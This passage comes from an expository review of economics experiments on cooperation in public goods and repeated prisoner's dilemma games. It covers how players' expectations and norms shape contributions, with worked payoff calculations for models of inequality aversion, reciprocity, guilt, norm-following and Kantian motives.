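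Average contributions in a public goods game can also hide the effect of a question if it leads some players to give more and others to give less. In an experiment on dividing money, Kurschilgen found that people's choices became more polarised when they had to think about what was morally right. Men moved towards choices that increased the total amount, and women towards more equal ones.

### Telling a partner what one expects

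So far, players' answers have been private. If other players can see an answer, it becomes a message, and the player who gives it may want to influence the others.

Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Making good cider out of bad apples*, used such messages in a two-person game. Each player had 20 points per round, and every point contributed gave both players 0.75 points. Each player earned 30 points if both contributed everything and 20 if neither contributed. The researchers had already used an online game to identify selfish players and conditional cooperators, who contribute more if the other person does. They paired players of the same type and told some pairs that their types matched, while players in the other pairs knew only their own type.

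The pairs played ten rounds without messages. The researchers then formed new pairs for another ten rounds, in which each player first stated how many points she expected her partner to contribute. The partner saw this number before deciding. Players earned nothing for accuracy, and the number was not binding.

The messages had no clear effect on conditional cooperators, or on selfish players who did not know their partner's type. But selfish players who knew their partner was also selfish contributed less and less over the first ten rounds. In the second half, when they could exchange expectations, their contributions rose from round to round, peaked shortly before the end, and fell to zero in the last round.

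Only five informed pairs and four uninformed pairs of selfish players took part. Over the first nine rounds with messages, every informed pair contributed more on average than every uninformed pair. The one-tailed p-value was 0.008, the lowest an exact rank test can give for groups of these sizes. The difference is striking, but with nine pairs it could still depend on a few unusual people.

Nagatsu and colleagues think the messages reassured the informed players. Each already knew there was no generous partner to exploit, and could take a high number from the other as a sign that he had also realised they could only make money by cooperating. The collapse in the last round supports this view, since players who simply disliked disappointing their partners would have had the same reason to contribute then. If the explanation is right, it should not matter whether the message is about what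 the partner will do or what he ought to do. Nagatsu and colleagues suggest testing this, which would be useful because "I expect 20 points from you" can mean either.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the messages from that of starting again with a new partner, because all pairs exchanged messages in the second half. It also had no group that stated expectations privately in the second half, which would have shown whether players responded to being asked or to the number they received. The numbers may not be honest predictions, because partners saw them. A selfish player who expects 5 points has good reason to write 20 if she thinks it will encourage her partner.

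### What the order of the questions can reveal

Researchers can detect whether asking players about their expectations changes how they play by randomising whether the questions come before or after the choice. They can also detect whether making the choice first changes the expectations players report.

In a repeated game, though, comparing the two orders isolates the effect of being asked only in the first round. A player who answers after her first choice has still answered before her second, and by the start of round 10 she has answered nine times in either order. If the questions have a lasting effect, both groups will show it, and the difference between them may be close to zero. The month-long collective-risk study found no order effect, which could rule out a difference between the two orders but not an effect of being asked every day.

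In Engel and Kurschilgen's experiment, for example, players always answered after choosing. Those who stated a minimum contributed 11 tokens on average, compared with 7 among those who were never asked. If half of those who answered had instead done so before choosing and also contributed 11, a researcher comparing only the two orders would have concluded that the question didn't affect contributions. But if the question caused the difference between 11 and 7, it raised contributions by more than half.

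Researchers can tell whether asking people about their expectations changes how they play only by including a control group that is never asked. The control group's instructions should not mention the question either, since reading about it may be enough to change how people play. Researchers can then measure how much the questions change contributions by comparing the groups. Because the control group states no beliefs, they still need to vary whether the other participants answer before or after choosing to find out whether making a choice changes the answers.

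## When does expecting cooperation make it pay to cooperate?

In a repeated game, even a player who cares only about her own earnings has a reason to predict what others will do. If they cooperate only as long as she does, she loses their cooperation in later rounds by defecting now. Whether she earns more by cooperating depends on how many later rounds she can expect and how likely the others are to respond this way.

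### The break-even belief

In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and his partner gets 0. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) use this version as a baseline in their review, *Direct reciprocity among humans*. Suppose the game continues with probability δ after each round, so that it lasts 1 / (1 − δ) rounds on average.

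A player who uses Always Defect defects in every round, while a player who uses Grim cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

If a player is sure that her partner uses Grim, she can also use Grim and earn 3 in every round, or always defect and earn 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after that. Cooperating pays at least as much if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

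Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Defecting gains her 2 points once but loses her 2 in each later round, so cooperating is at least as good only if she expects at least one later round.

Usually she isn't sure about her partner. With a continuation probability of 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average, and her expected earnings over the whole game are as follows.

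| Her strategy | Partner uses Grim | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Always Defect | 8 | 4 | 20 |

Suppose for now that a selfish player's partner either uses Grim, with probability *p*, or always defects. By using Grim herself, she gains 4 points against a Grim partner and loses 1 against a defector. She therefore expects to gain or break even by cooperating if 4*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, or *p* ≥ 0.2. She should cooperate in the first round even if she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that her partner will defect, because she can lose only 1 point but could gain 4.

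For other continuation probabilities δ above 0.5, the break-even belief is (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1). It falls from 0.5 when δ is 0.6 to about 0.06 when δ is 0.9.

This calculation uses only empirical expectations. The partner's beliefs about what one ought to do affect a selfish player's choice only if they help her predict what he will do.

Besides his next move, she also has to predict how he would respond if she defected. The last column of the table shows that she does better by defecting against a partner who always cooperates, because he never retaliates. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her partner uses Grim, a 30 per cent chance that he always cooperates and a 20 per cent chance that he always defects. She then expects an 80 per cent chance of cooperation in the first round, but she still earns 0.6 points more on average by always defecting than by using Grim. If a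 researcher asked her only how likely her partner is to cooperate, she would give the same answer as someone who is 80 per cent sure of a Grim partner and should cooperate.

In a larger group, a player needs to be more confident that each of the others will cooperate. In the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each and a continuation probability of 0.75, suppose that conditional cooperators contribute everything until anyone fails to, and that everyone else contributes nothing. A player who contributes everything gains 50 tokens over the whole game if all three of the others are conditional cooperators, and loses 10 otherwise. Contributing therefore pays if she believes there is at least a one in six chance that all three are conditional cooperators. If she judges each of them independently and thinks them equally likely to be conditional cooperators, she needs to put that chance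 at about 55 per cent or more for each person.

### How accurate players' predictions are

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024), 302 participants played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new partner. In one condition, each game lasted exactly eight rounds. In the other, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games also lasted eight rounds on average. Each player earned 51 points in a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22. By the same calculation as before, a selfish player in the indefinite game should choose Grim over Always Defect if she believes there is at least a 19 per cent chance that her partner uses Grim.

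Aoyagi and colleagues did not mention beliefs until everyone had played four games, to avoid influencing how people approached the game. From then on, players chose an action in each round and then stated, from 0 to 100, how likely their partner was to cooperate in that round. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a prize. The questions did not noticeably change first-round cooperation.

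In the later games, average predictions were within one percentage point of actual cooperation in the finite game and within two points over the first eight rounds of the indefinite game. Errors were larger in some individual rounds. Players in the indefinite game underestimated cooperation by 11 points in the first round, and players in the finite game overestimated it near the end, by 9.5 points in round seven.

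Players also revised their predictions quickly. If a player cooperated in the first round and her partner defected, she lowered her estimate of the chance that he would cooperate in the next round by more than 40 points on average. The revised predictions were not always accurate. Aoyagi and colleagues checked whether players in the indefinite game correctly judged cooperation to be unlikely, uncertain or likely. Only 29 per cent of predictions were right after the player had cooperated and the partner had defected, compared with 79 per cent after the player had defected and the partner had cooperated.

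In 58 per cent of cases, players' first-round predictions differed by more than 20 points from the cooperation rate they had experienced in earlier games, so they were not simply reporting what they had seen.

### Known and unknown endings

About 80 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of both games, but by round eight of the finite game fewer than 20 per cent did. Players anticipated this decline. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance that their partner would cooperate again at less than 60 per cent in the finite game and more than 95 per cent in the indefinite one. Their partners had behaved the same way in both games up to that point, so players must have taken the rules of the game into account.

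Their remaining optimism helps explain why cooperation in the finite game lasted as long as it did. A selfish player who has reached round seven with a cooperative partner will defect in round eight whatever she does now. If she also defects in round seven, she earns 12 points more in that round, but her partner will then probably defect in round eight. If she waits, she earns 24 points more in round eight, provided he still cooperates. Even if she is certain that he will cooperate in round seven, waiting is worthwhile only if he is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate in round eight. Average predictions were close enough to this threshold that a small error could change whether a selfish player waited.

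Players who had cooperated with each other for six rounds overestimated cooperation in round seven by 13 points. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that, if they acted optimally on their beliefs, 80 per cent of players in the finite game would cooperate for longer than was actually profitable. With experience, players defected earlier and expected others to defect earlier, but their beliefs still lagged somewhat behind their behaviour.

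### What cooperators and defectors believe

Players who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves in both games, but the gap was larger in the indefinite game, where the ending was unknown. Among players whose first-round prediction put the partner's chance of cooperating below 50 per cent, 39 per cent cooperated in the indefinite game and 55 per cent in the finite game. Among those who put it above 50 per cent, 94 per cent cooperated in the indefinite game and 87 per cent in the finite game.

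Predictions for single rounds can also reveal something about the strategies players expect. Suppose a player considers only three strategies possible, Always Defect, Always Cooperate and Grim, and gives her partner a 60 per cent chance of cooperating in the first round. She must then put the chance of Always Defect at 40 per cent. She defects, her partner cooperates, and she gives him a 10 per cent chance of cooperating in the next round. Since a Grim partner would retaliate, only an Always Cooperate partner would cooperate again. She must therefore have initially put the chance of Always Cooperate at 6 per cent (10 per cent of 60 per cent) and the chance of Grim at 54 per cent.

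Aoyagi and colleagues applied this reasoning to ten strategies, grouping players by the strategy that best fitted their choices. Most groups played a strategy that was optimal or nearly optimal given their estimated beliefs. In the indefinite game, players who always defected expected their partners to do the same.

Two groups were exceptions. Players who always defected in the finite game mostly expected their partners to cooperate for six rounds, so they gave up a good deal of money. Players who always cooperated in the indefinite game mostly expected others to cooperate unconditionally, and would have earned the most by always defecting. They may have cared about their partners' earnings as well as their own, but only about 5 per cent of players were in this group, so the estimate of their beliefs is very imprecise. The method also assumes that players update their beliefs as probability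 theory requires and that everyone in a group has the same beliefs.

### Asking about whole strategies

In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) needed fewer assumptions because they asked about strategies directly. Their 394 students played 25 games with changing partners and a continuation probability of 0.75. Before each game, each student chose one of ten strategies for a computer to carry out. In the first and last games, students also estimated how many of the others had chosen each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates.

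Mutual cooperation gave each player 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the group. Mutual defection always gave each player 25, while a lone defector got 50 and the partner got 12. If the partner uses either Grim or Always Defect, a selfish player gains from cooperating only when the chance of Grim is at least 81 per cent at the lowest cooperation payoff, 27 per cent at the middle one and 16 per cent at the highest. Selfish players could therefore have reason to cooperate in all three groups, but those in the lowest-payoff group had to be very confident that their partner would use Grim.

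The students' choices followed this pattern. In the first game, 68 per cent chose a strategy that began with defection when mutual cooperation paid 32, compared with 30 per cent when it paid 48. Their beliefs changed less than their choices. Gill and Rosokha calculated that, given what students believed, always defecting was at least close to optimal for 97 per cent of them at the lowest payoff but only 7 per cent at the highest. A moderately optimistic student could therefore have good reason to defect in the low-payoff group and cooperate in the high-payoff group.

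Many students started with only vague expectations. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) reanalyzed the same data and grouped students with similar beliefs. In the first game, 187 students were in groups whose members considered the ten strategies roughly equally likely. By the last game, the number had fallen to 113.

Beliefs also became more accurate. At the lowest payoff, students initially expected too much cooperation, but this error shrank over the 25 games. Those who had met more cooperative partners were more optimistic at the end. Students who had expected complete cooperation at the start were still about 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of later games than those who had expected none. Gill and Rosokha's estimate accounts for each student's own first choice and experience in the previous game.

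They also found that students who scored as trusting on a questionnaire were more optimistic than others in the last game but not in the first. These students responded more strongly to cooperative partners, while less trusting students responded more strongly to uncooperative ones. Two people with the same experiences could therefore end up with different expectations.

Only a quarter of the students chose the best strategy given their beliefs in the first game, although half came within about 3 per cent of the best expected payoff. In the experiment reported in *Facing the Grim Truth*, many people failed to choose the most profitable strategy even without uncertainty about the other player, which they knew was a robot using Grim. Some defected and then cooperated again, although this could not win back the robot's cooperation.

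### Adding norms to the calculation

None of these experiments measured what players thought others considered right. *Inequality, social norms and cooperation* (Teyssier and Wieczorek, 2025) did so in an online experiment with 500 Americans. Participants played in groups of 50 and changed partners every round, and the game continued with a probability of 0.95. A defector would rarely meet the same partner again soon, so the threat of retaliation had to come from the group as a whole.

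Before choosing their strategies, participants stated whether one should cooperate (a personal normative belief), what share of their group would say so (a normative expectation), and what share would cooperate in the first round (an empirical expectation). In some groups, everyone had the same endowment, either 10 or 20 points. In others, half the members had 10 and half had 20, and the gains from cooperation were split either equally or in proportion to the endowments.

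| | Equal endowments | Unequal, equal split | Unequal, proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think one should cooperate | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| Average normative expectation | 74% | 63% | 60% |
| Average empirical expectation | 66% | 63% | 57% |
| Cooperate in the first round | 74% | 67% | 65% |

The proportional split is the most informative comparison because it leaves the selfish reasons to cooperate unchanged. All payoffs are twice as large for a player with 20 points as for one with 10, so cooperation becomes profitable at the same continuation probability for both, and for players in the equal groups. Yet people expected less cooperation and less approval of it, so inequality seems to have changed what they expected of each other.

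Teyssier and Wieczorek conclude that inequality reduced cooperation mainly by weakening the norm. The evidence from first-round choices is weak, because the difference in cooperation between equal and unequal groups was not statistically significant after controlling for individual characteristics. Long-run strategies differed more clearly. In the equal groups, 51 per cent chose to always cooperate and 11 per cent to always defect, compared with about a third and a quarter in the unequal groups. Beliefs accounted for only part of this difference.

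Empirical expectations also predicted individual choices better than normative expectations did. A participant who expected everyone to cooperate was an estimated 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round than one who expected nobody to, if their other beliefs were the same. The corresponding estimate for normative expectations was 14 points and was not statistically significant.

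Teyssier and Wieczorek also report a large effect of personal normative beliefs, with a coefficient of 0.62. But they entered both expectations into the regression as differences from the participant's own view, so this coefficient is the difference between someone who scores 1 on all three beliefs and someone who scores 0 on all three. Subtracting the other two coefficients gives the difference between two people who differ only in their personal view, which is about 11 points (0.617 − 0.138 − 0.370). By this reading, predictions of behaviour mattered most, as we would expect if players were selfish.

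Normative expectations may still have influenced which cooperative strategy people chose. Participants who thought more of the others approved of cooperation were more likely to choose to always cooperate and less likely to choose Grim, while those who predicted more cooperation were more likely to choose either strategy. Perhaps people who see cooperation as a shared obligation are less willing to stop cooperating as punishment.

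However, these participants never experienced a repeated game. They spent about five minutes answering questions and choosing strategies, and the researchers calculated the results afterwards. Half of those in the equal groups said they would cooperate even after a round in which they and their partner had both defected, which suggests that many were not thinking about retaliation, or had not thought much about the game.

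Explaining cooperation under inequality does not always require norms, either. In *Cooperation under the shadow of inequality*, Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) varied how equally two players in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma shared the gains from mutual cooperation. A model in which players cared only about their own money accurately predicted average cooperation rates, although some individuals did care about fairness to others.

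## Why would expectations matter to a player who gains nothing by cooperating?

A player who cares only about money keeps all her tokens in the last round of a repeated public goods game, whatever she expects of the others. But Fehr and Schmidt (1999) compiled results for 1,042 players in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* and found that 27 per cent still contributed something in the last round.

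Theorists explain such contributions by assuming that players have a second motive besides money. The motives they propose depend on different beliefs, so it matters which expectations a researcher asks about.

### Dislike of inequality

In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, players dislike earning less than others and may also dislike earning more. A player's utility is

own earnings − α × (how far others are ahead of her) − β × (how far she is ahead of others).

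Each gap is an average over all the other players, counting as zero for any player to whom it does not apply. The weight β is less than 1, and it is no larger than α because people usually mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

In the four-player game with 20 tokens, everyone gets the same amount from the pot, so players' earnings differ only by the tokens they keep. Suppose a player expects the other three to give 8 tokens each. If she gives 7, she earns half a token more than if she gave 8, but being one token ahead of each of them lowers her utility by β. If she gives 9, she loses half a token and also falls behind. She therefore gives exactly 8 if β is above ½, and nothing if it is below ½. Her contribution depends on her empirical expectation, not on what the others think she ought to do.

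Her choice depends on how she expects the contributions to be distributed. Suppose she expects two of the others to give 20 tokens each and the third to give nothing, an average of about 13. For each token she keeps, she gains half a token and reduces her disadvantage to the free rider, which adds α/3 to her utility. She also gets further ahead of the two contributors, which subtracts 2β/3. Because β is below 1 and no larger than α, the gains always exceed the loss, so she gives nothing. If she had expected 13 tokens from each of the three, she could have given 13.

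One player who is sure to free-ride can therefore stop everyone else in a group of four from contributing. More generally, Fehr and Schmidt show that nobody contributes in equilibrium if more than *a*(*n* − 1)/2 of the *n* players are sure to free-ride, where *a* is what a contributor gets back from each token contributed. The threshold here is 0.75, so one free-rider exceeds it.

This fits the low contributions in last rounds, but so does plain selfishness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which players could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions. About 80 per cent of them contributed everything in the last round, while most of the same people gave little or nothing when they could not punish. Selfish players would never pay to punish in a last round, so if everyone had been selfish, nobody would have had reason to fear punishment.

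### Reciprocity

Reciprocal players want to be kind to people who are kind to them and unkind to people who are not. They may look like players who cooperate to keep a partner cooperating, but *Why social preferences matter* stresses that they respond this way even when they gain nothing from it.

Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, apply this idea to a public goods game with three players, who also have 20 tokens and get back half of each token they contribute. They measure the kindness of a contribution by how far it exceeds 10 tokens, the midpoint between the least and the most a player can give. To her earnings, a reciprocal player adds

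*r* × (own contribution − 10) × (the sum of the others' expected kindness),

where *r* is how much she cares about reciprocity.

In a group of four, a player who expects 8 tokens from each of the others puts their total kindness at −6, so she has no reason to be kind in return and gives nothing. If she expects 12 from each, their total kindness is +6, and each token she gives costs her half a token but adds 6*r* in utility. She gives all 20 if *r* is above 1/12. A reciprocal player switches from giving nothing to giving everything once her expectation is high enough, while a player who dislikes inequality matches what she expects. Real players are unlikely to be so extreme, and Dufwenberg and colleagues tested only whether contributions rose with expectations.

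The theorists chose the midpoint of 10. Bicchieri and Sontuoso object that such theories assume all players have the same fixed idea of what is fair or kind, although these ideas vary between groups and situations. Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, see less conflict. They suggest that the desire for fairness or reciprocity is stable, while a group's norms define what counts as fair or kind. If a group regards 15 tokens as the standard, its members might consider a contribution of 12 unkind. Normative expectations would then influence reciprocal players too, but only indirectly.

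### Guilt at disappointing others

A guilt-averse player dislikes giving less than she thinks the others predict she will give. Dufwenberg and colleagues subtract from her earnings

*g* × (the number of tokens by which she falls short of that prediction).

Suppose she thinks the others predict 12 tokens. Each token she gives short of 12 earns her half a token but lowers her utility by *g*, so she gives 12 if *g* is above ½ and nothing if it is below. She never gives more than 12, because that would only cost her money. Her choice depends on her second-order empirical belief, not on her own prediction of what the others will give.

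D'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020) note in *Social Norms with Private Values* that the desire to avoid guilt resembles norm-following, since breaking a norm also disappoints others. But Fehr and Schurtenberger point out that once most people break the norm, guilt no longer gives a player any reason to comply.

Dufwenberg and colleagues asked 255 participants in a one-shot game how much they expected the others to contribute and how much they thought the others expected from them. The results were consistent with both reciprocity and guilt. This is not very surprising, since people who expect a lot from others often think others expect a lot from them.

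### Weighing money against a norm

The simplest model of norm-following adds a term for how appropriate an action is. Kölle and Quercia write a player's utility as

own earnings + γ × *N*(contribution),

where *N* is the rating of the contribution on a scale from −1 to 1. The weight γ measures how much she cares about the norm, in tokens she would give up for one more point of appropriateness.

The spectators in their study gave average ratings of −0.79 for contributing nothing, 0.28 for 10 tokens and 0.69 for all 20. The table shows the player's utility for three values of γ. It leaves out what she receives from the others' contributions, because her own choice doesn't affect it.

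| Contribution | Utility | γ = 3 | γ = 8 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 − 0.79γ | **17.6** | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 15 + 0.28γ | 15.8 | **17.2** | 19.2 |
| 20 | 10 + 0.69γ | 12.1 | 15.5 | **20.4** |

Giving 10 tokens is better than giving nothing if 15 + 0.28γ is more than 20 − 0.79γ, that is, if γ is above 5 / 1.07, or about 4.7. Giving 20 is better than giving 10 if γ is above 5 / 0.41, or about 12.2. Between those values, giving 10 is the best of the three options.

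Someone who agrees that giving everything is most appropriate can therefore still do best by giving only part. The first ten tokens cost her 5 and raise the rating by 1.07 points, while the next ten cost the same and raise it by only 0.41. If she gives half, a researcher cannot conclude that she thinks people ought to give half.

If she can choose any whole number of tokens, the ratings imply that she still gives nothing when γ is below 4.7. She gives 10 tokens when γ is between 4.7 and about 9.3, 15 when it is between about 9.3 and about 17.9, and all 20 when it is higher. She skips the numbers in between because the spectators' approval rose most sharply at multiples of five.

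Other formulas imply smoother behaviour. In Fehr and Schurtenberger's model, discomfort grows with the square of the shortfall from the norm. If the norm is 20 tokens and the weight on the squared shortfall is 0.05, the player gives 15. Very small violations cause her almost no discomfort, so she always gives at least slightly less than the norm.

In Kölle and Quercia's basic formula, empirical expectations do not affect how much a player who gains nothing by cooperating contributes. She contributes the same amount whether she expects the others to give nothing or everything, as long as the ratings stay the same.

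### Following a norm only if others do

In Bicchieri's account, a player needs both expectations before she is willing to follow the norm. Bicchieri's utility function, which she and Sontuoso present, takes the player's payoff and subtracts *k* times the largest loss that a violation causes any other player. Suppose the rule is to contribute everything if the others do. If the other three contribute 20 tokens each and she keeps hers, she gains 10 tokens and each of them loses 10, so she follows the rule if *k* is above 1.

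The function has no separate terms for the two expectations. It applies when the conditions for following the norm already hold. A later version by Bicchieri and Sontuoso makes one of these conditions explicit by dropping the norm term unless the player believes that all the others will follow some rule of behaviour. If she doubts even one of them, she considers only her own earnings.

That is a strict requirement. Kölle and Quercia suggest a more gradual alternative, in which γ rises with the compliance a player expects. They also mention that expectations could change the ratings instead, so that a player who expects low contributions would come to think they are acceptable. If only γ changes, she still thinks people ought to give more but cares less about it.

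They report some evidence for the first idea. When they estimated a separate γ for each player, it correlated strongly with how much the player expected the others to contribute (a rank correlation of 0.80). But each of the 64 players made only one choice in this game, and the researchers used the same ratings for everyone, so a player who gave a lot automatically received a high γ. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the fact that players who expected high contributions also contributed a lot themselves, which several of the other theories predict as well.

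### Two stable outcomes under one norm

If γ depends on expected compliance, the same norm can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose giving at least 10 tokens counts as complying, and each player's γ is 15 times the share of others she expects to comply. With the three choices in the table, she gives nothing if she expects fewer than about 31 per cent of the others to comply, 10 tokens if she expects between 31 and 81 per cent, and 20 if she expects more.

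Now suppose everyone is like this and starts out expecting 25 per cent of the others to comply. Then γ is 3.75 and nobody gives anything. In the next round they expect no compliance, and contributions stay at zero. If they start out expecting 50 per cent, γ is 7.5 and everyone gives 10. They have seen everyone comply, so γ rises to 15 and they all give 20 from then on. Both outcomes are stable because the players' expectations turn out to be right. The payoffs, the ratings and the players' concern for the norm are the same in both cases.

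Both outcomes can also persist when players differ. Suppose 20 per cent of players care only about money, 20 per cent always have a γ of 15, and the other 60 per cent are conditional as before. In the uncooperative outcome, only the 20 per cent whose γ is always 15 comply. The conditional players have a γ of 3 and give nothing, so the average contribution is 4 tokens. In the cooperative outcome, 80 per cent comply. The conditional players have a γ of 12 and give 10 tokens each, so the average is 10.

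With 35 per cent committed players and 45 per cent conditional ones, the uncooperative outcome disappears. Even if the conditional players expect only the committed ones to comply, their γ is 5.25, and they give 10 tokens. A moderate increase in the number of committed people can have a large effect on everyone else.

*Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) reports that multiple outcomes and sudden shifts between them are common in models of norms. It reviews an early model by the economist George Akerlof in which the cost of breaking a norm rises with the share of people who believe in it, not the share who follow it. People may then comply with a norm they privately reject because breaking it would damage their reputation.

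Two stable outcomes are therefore not evidence for any particular motive. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the four players can also settle on any common contribution, including zero, if they all dislike earning more than the others strongly enough. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes a split between high and low cooperation in public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages. Its model assumes that players are partly altruistic and dislike giving the same as their peers gave in the previous round, which is almost the opposite of conformity.

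### A Kantian alternative

*Norms and norm change* (Alger, 2025) explains cooperation without relying on beliefs about what others approve of. A Kantian player asks what she would earn if everyone acted as she does. When players in the four-person game can give only 0 or 20 tokens, each earns 40 if all contribute and 20 if nobody does, so she concludes that contributing is right. Her personal normative belief follows from the payoffs, whereas most other models take it as given.

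If she keeps her tokens, she gains 10 but suffers a moral penalty of κ times the 20 tokens that everyone would lose if they all did the same. A purely Kantian player therefore contributes if κ is at least ½, whatever she expects from the others.

Alger combines this motive with Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality, which brings empirical expectations back in. For this game, her formula implies that a player contributes if she expects at least the following share of the others to do so:

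(½ + α − κ) / (α + β).

A player with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.3 has a threshold of 1.25 if κ is 0, so she never contributes. If κ is 0.4, the threshold is 0.75, and she contributes only if she expects all three of the others to. If κ is 0.6, she needs to expect only two of them to contribute. If κ is 1, the threshold is zero and she always contributes. The formula can explain why some people always contribute, some never do, and others decide based on what they expect the rest of the group to do.

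It also implies that the size of the public benefit affects thresholds. In a group where nobody contributes, a higher benefit changes nothing unless it turns at least one person into a committed contributor. Some conditional players may then follow, as they did in the example with 35 per cent.

Alger illustrates the theory with preferences estimated for 95 people from an earlier experiment, few of whom were conditional contributors. A simulated game among all of them had only one equilibrium at each benefit level she tried. When contributing cost 1, 14 people contributed if each contribution gave everyone a benefit of 0.05, and 68 did if the benefit was 0.15. In this population, expectations would matter much less than payoffs. However, these results are calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody played the game with 95 people.

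### What happens if only one belief changes

The theories make different predictions when a player's beliefs differ from each other. Suppose she expects each of the others to give 8 tokens, thinks they expect 12 from her, and thinks they believe everyone ought to give 20. The table shows how much she gives under each theory if the motive is strong, and what happens if one belief changes while the others stay the same. For simplicity, norm-followers here give exactly what they think others consider right.

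| Motive | Original beliefs | She expects 20 from each, not 8 | She thinks they predict 4 from her, not 12 | She thinks they consider 5 right, not 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of inequality | 8 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Reciprocity | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Guilt | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Norm-following | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Conditional norm-following | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Purely Kantian | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

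The conditional norm-follower gives *more* when she thinks the others demand less. She ignored the norm of 20 tokens because she did not expect the others to follow it, but she is willing to follow the lower norm because she expects them to give at least 5. This pattern would be good evidence for Bicchieri's account, since none of the other theories in the table predicts it.

Another test would start with a player who expects no contributions and thinks nobody considers contributing an obligation. A simple norm-follower would begin to contribute if her normative expectation alone rose, and a player who dislikes inequality would do so if her empirical expectation alone rose. A conditional norm-follower would contribute only if both rose. Inequality aversion and reciprocity are harder to tell apart because both depend on empirical expectations. A researcher could raise a player's empirical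 expectation from 2 tokens to 8, which should lead her to give more if she dislikes inequality but make no difference if she is reciprocal.

It is difficult to change one belief without changing the others. Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019), in *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, told some participants that most people in an earlier experiment had not lied, and others that most had disapproved of lying. Participants took honest behaviour as a strong sign that people disapproved of lying, but did not take disapproval as a strong sign of honesty. If the same is true of public goods games, telling players that others contribute a lot will also raise their normative expectations, and probably their beliefs about what others predict they will do. An increase in contributions would then fit every theory in the table except the purely Kantian one.

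Information about what others approve of may be easier to interpret, but it can still change what players expect others to do. D'Adda and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dictator game, in which the partner makes no choice, so we cannot learn from their game whether a player would follow a norm of cooperation only if her partner did too.

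## Do people cooperate only if others do, and do they think that is right?

A player who expects each of the others to contribute 12 tokens and contributes 12 herself may be matching what she expects, or she might contribute 12 whatever they did. To find out, researchers ask players what they would contribute for each possible level of the others' contributions. This lets researchers see directly how a player's contribution depends on those of the others, without players having to predict anything.

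### The contribution table

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, introduced this method in a public goods game with 44 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and each student had 20 tokens. Each token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a player lost 0.6 tokens for each token she contributed.

Each student made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen. She first decided how many tokens to contribute, as in an ordinary public goods game. She then filled in a 21-row table with how much she would contribute for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens.

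A participant then rolled a four-sided die to select one member of each group. That member contributed the amount given by her table, while the other three contributed what they had chosen in the ordinary decision. Suppose these three contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the fourth player had entered 5 in the row for 6, she contributed 5 and the pot held 23. Each member received 9.2 from it, so the fourth player ended up with 24.2 tokens. If she had entered 0 in that row, she would have ended up with 27.2.

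A selfish player should enter 0 in every row, because contributing loses her money whatever the others give. She can't influence them either, since they have already decided and the group plays only once. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore treat entries that rise with the others' contributions as a clear measure of conditional cooperation.

### Sorting players into types

Fischbacher and colleagues classified a student as a conditional cooperator if her entries rose with the others' contributions, either without ever falling or with only small exceptions. In the second case, they required a positive rank correlation significant at the 1 per cent level. Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, but only four of them matched the others exactly in every row. Most gave somewhat less, and only about 12 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average.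 Fischbacher and colleagues therefore expected contributions to fall if such people played repeatedly.

Another 13 students were free riders, who entered 0 in every row. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which they roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three, one contributed a single token in every row and two had no recognisable pattern. Nobody entered the same large amount in every row.

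The ordinary decisions were mostly consistent with the tables. Conditional cooperators contributed 8.4 tokens on average and free riders 2.0. The free riders' contributions varied a lot, so one or two of them probably gave a large amount while most gave nothing. Perhaps they hoped that the fourth player would be a conditional cooperator and give more in response, but they would still have lost tokens if that player exactly matched the average of the other three. An extra token from a free rider would raise that average by a third of a token, so the fourth player would add about a third of a token, and the free rider would get back only about 0.53 tokens in total.

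In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperators were the largest group, free riders were common, and people who always gave the same positive amount were very rare. Thöni and Volk also found that researchers had not always classified players by the same criteria, and proposed new ones. By the new criteria, a player is a conditional cooperator if her entries never fall as the others give more, or if the correlation between her entries and the others' contributions is at least 0.5.

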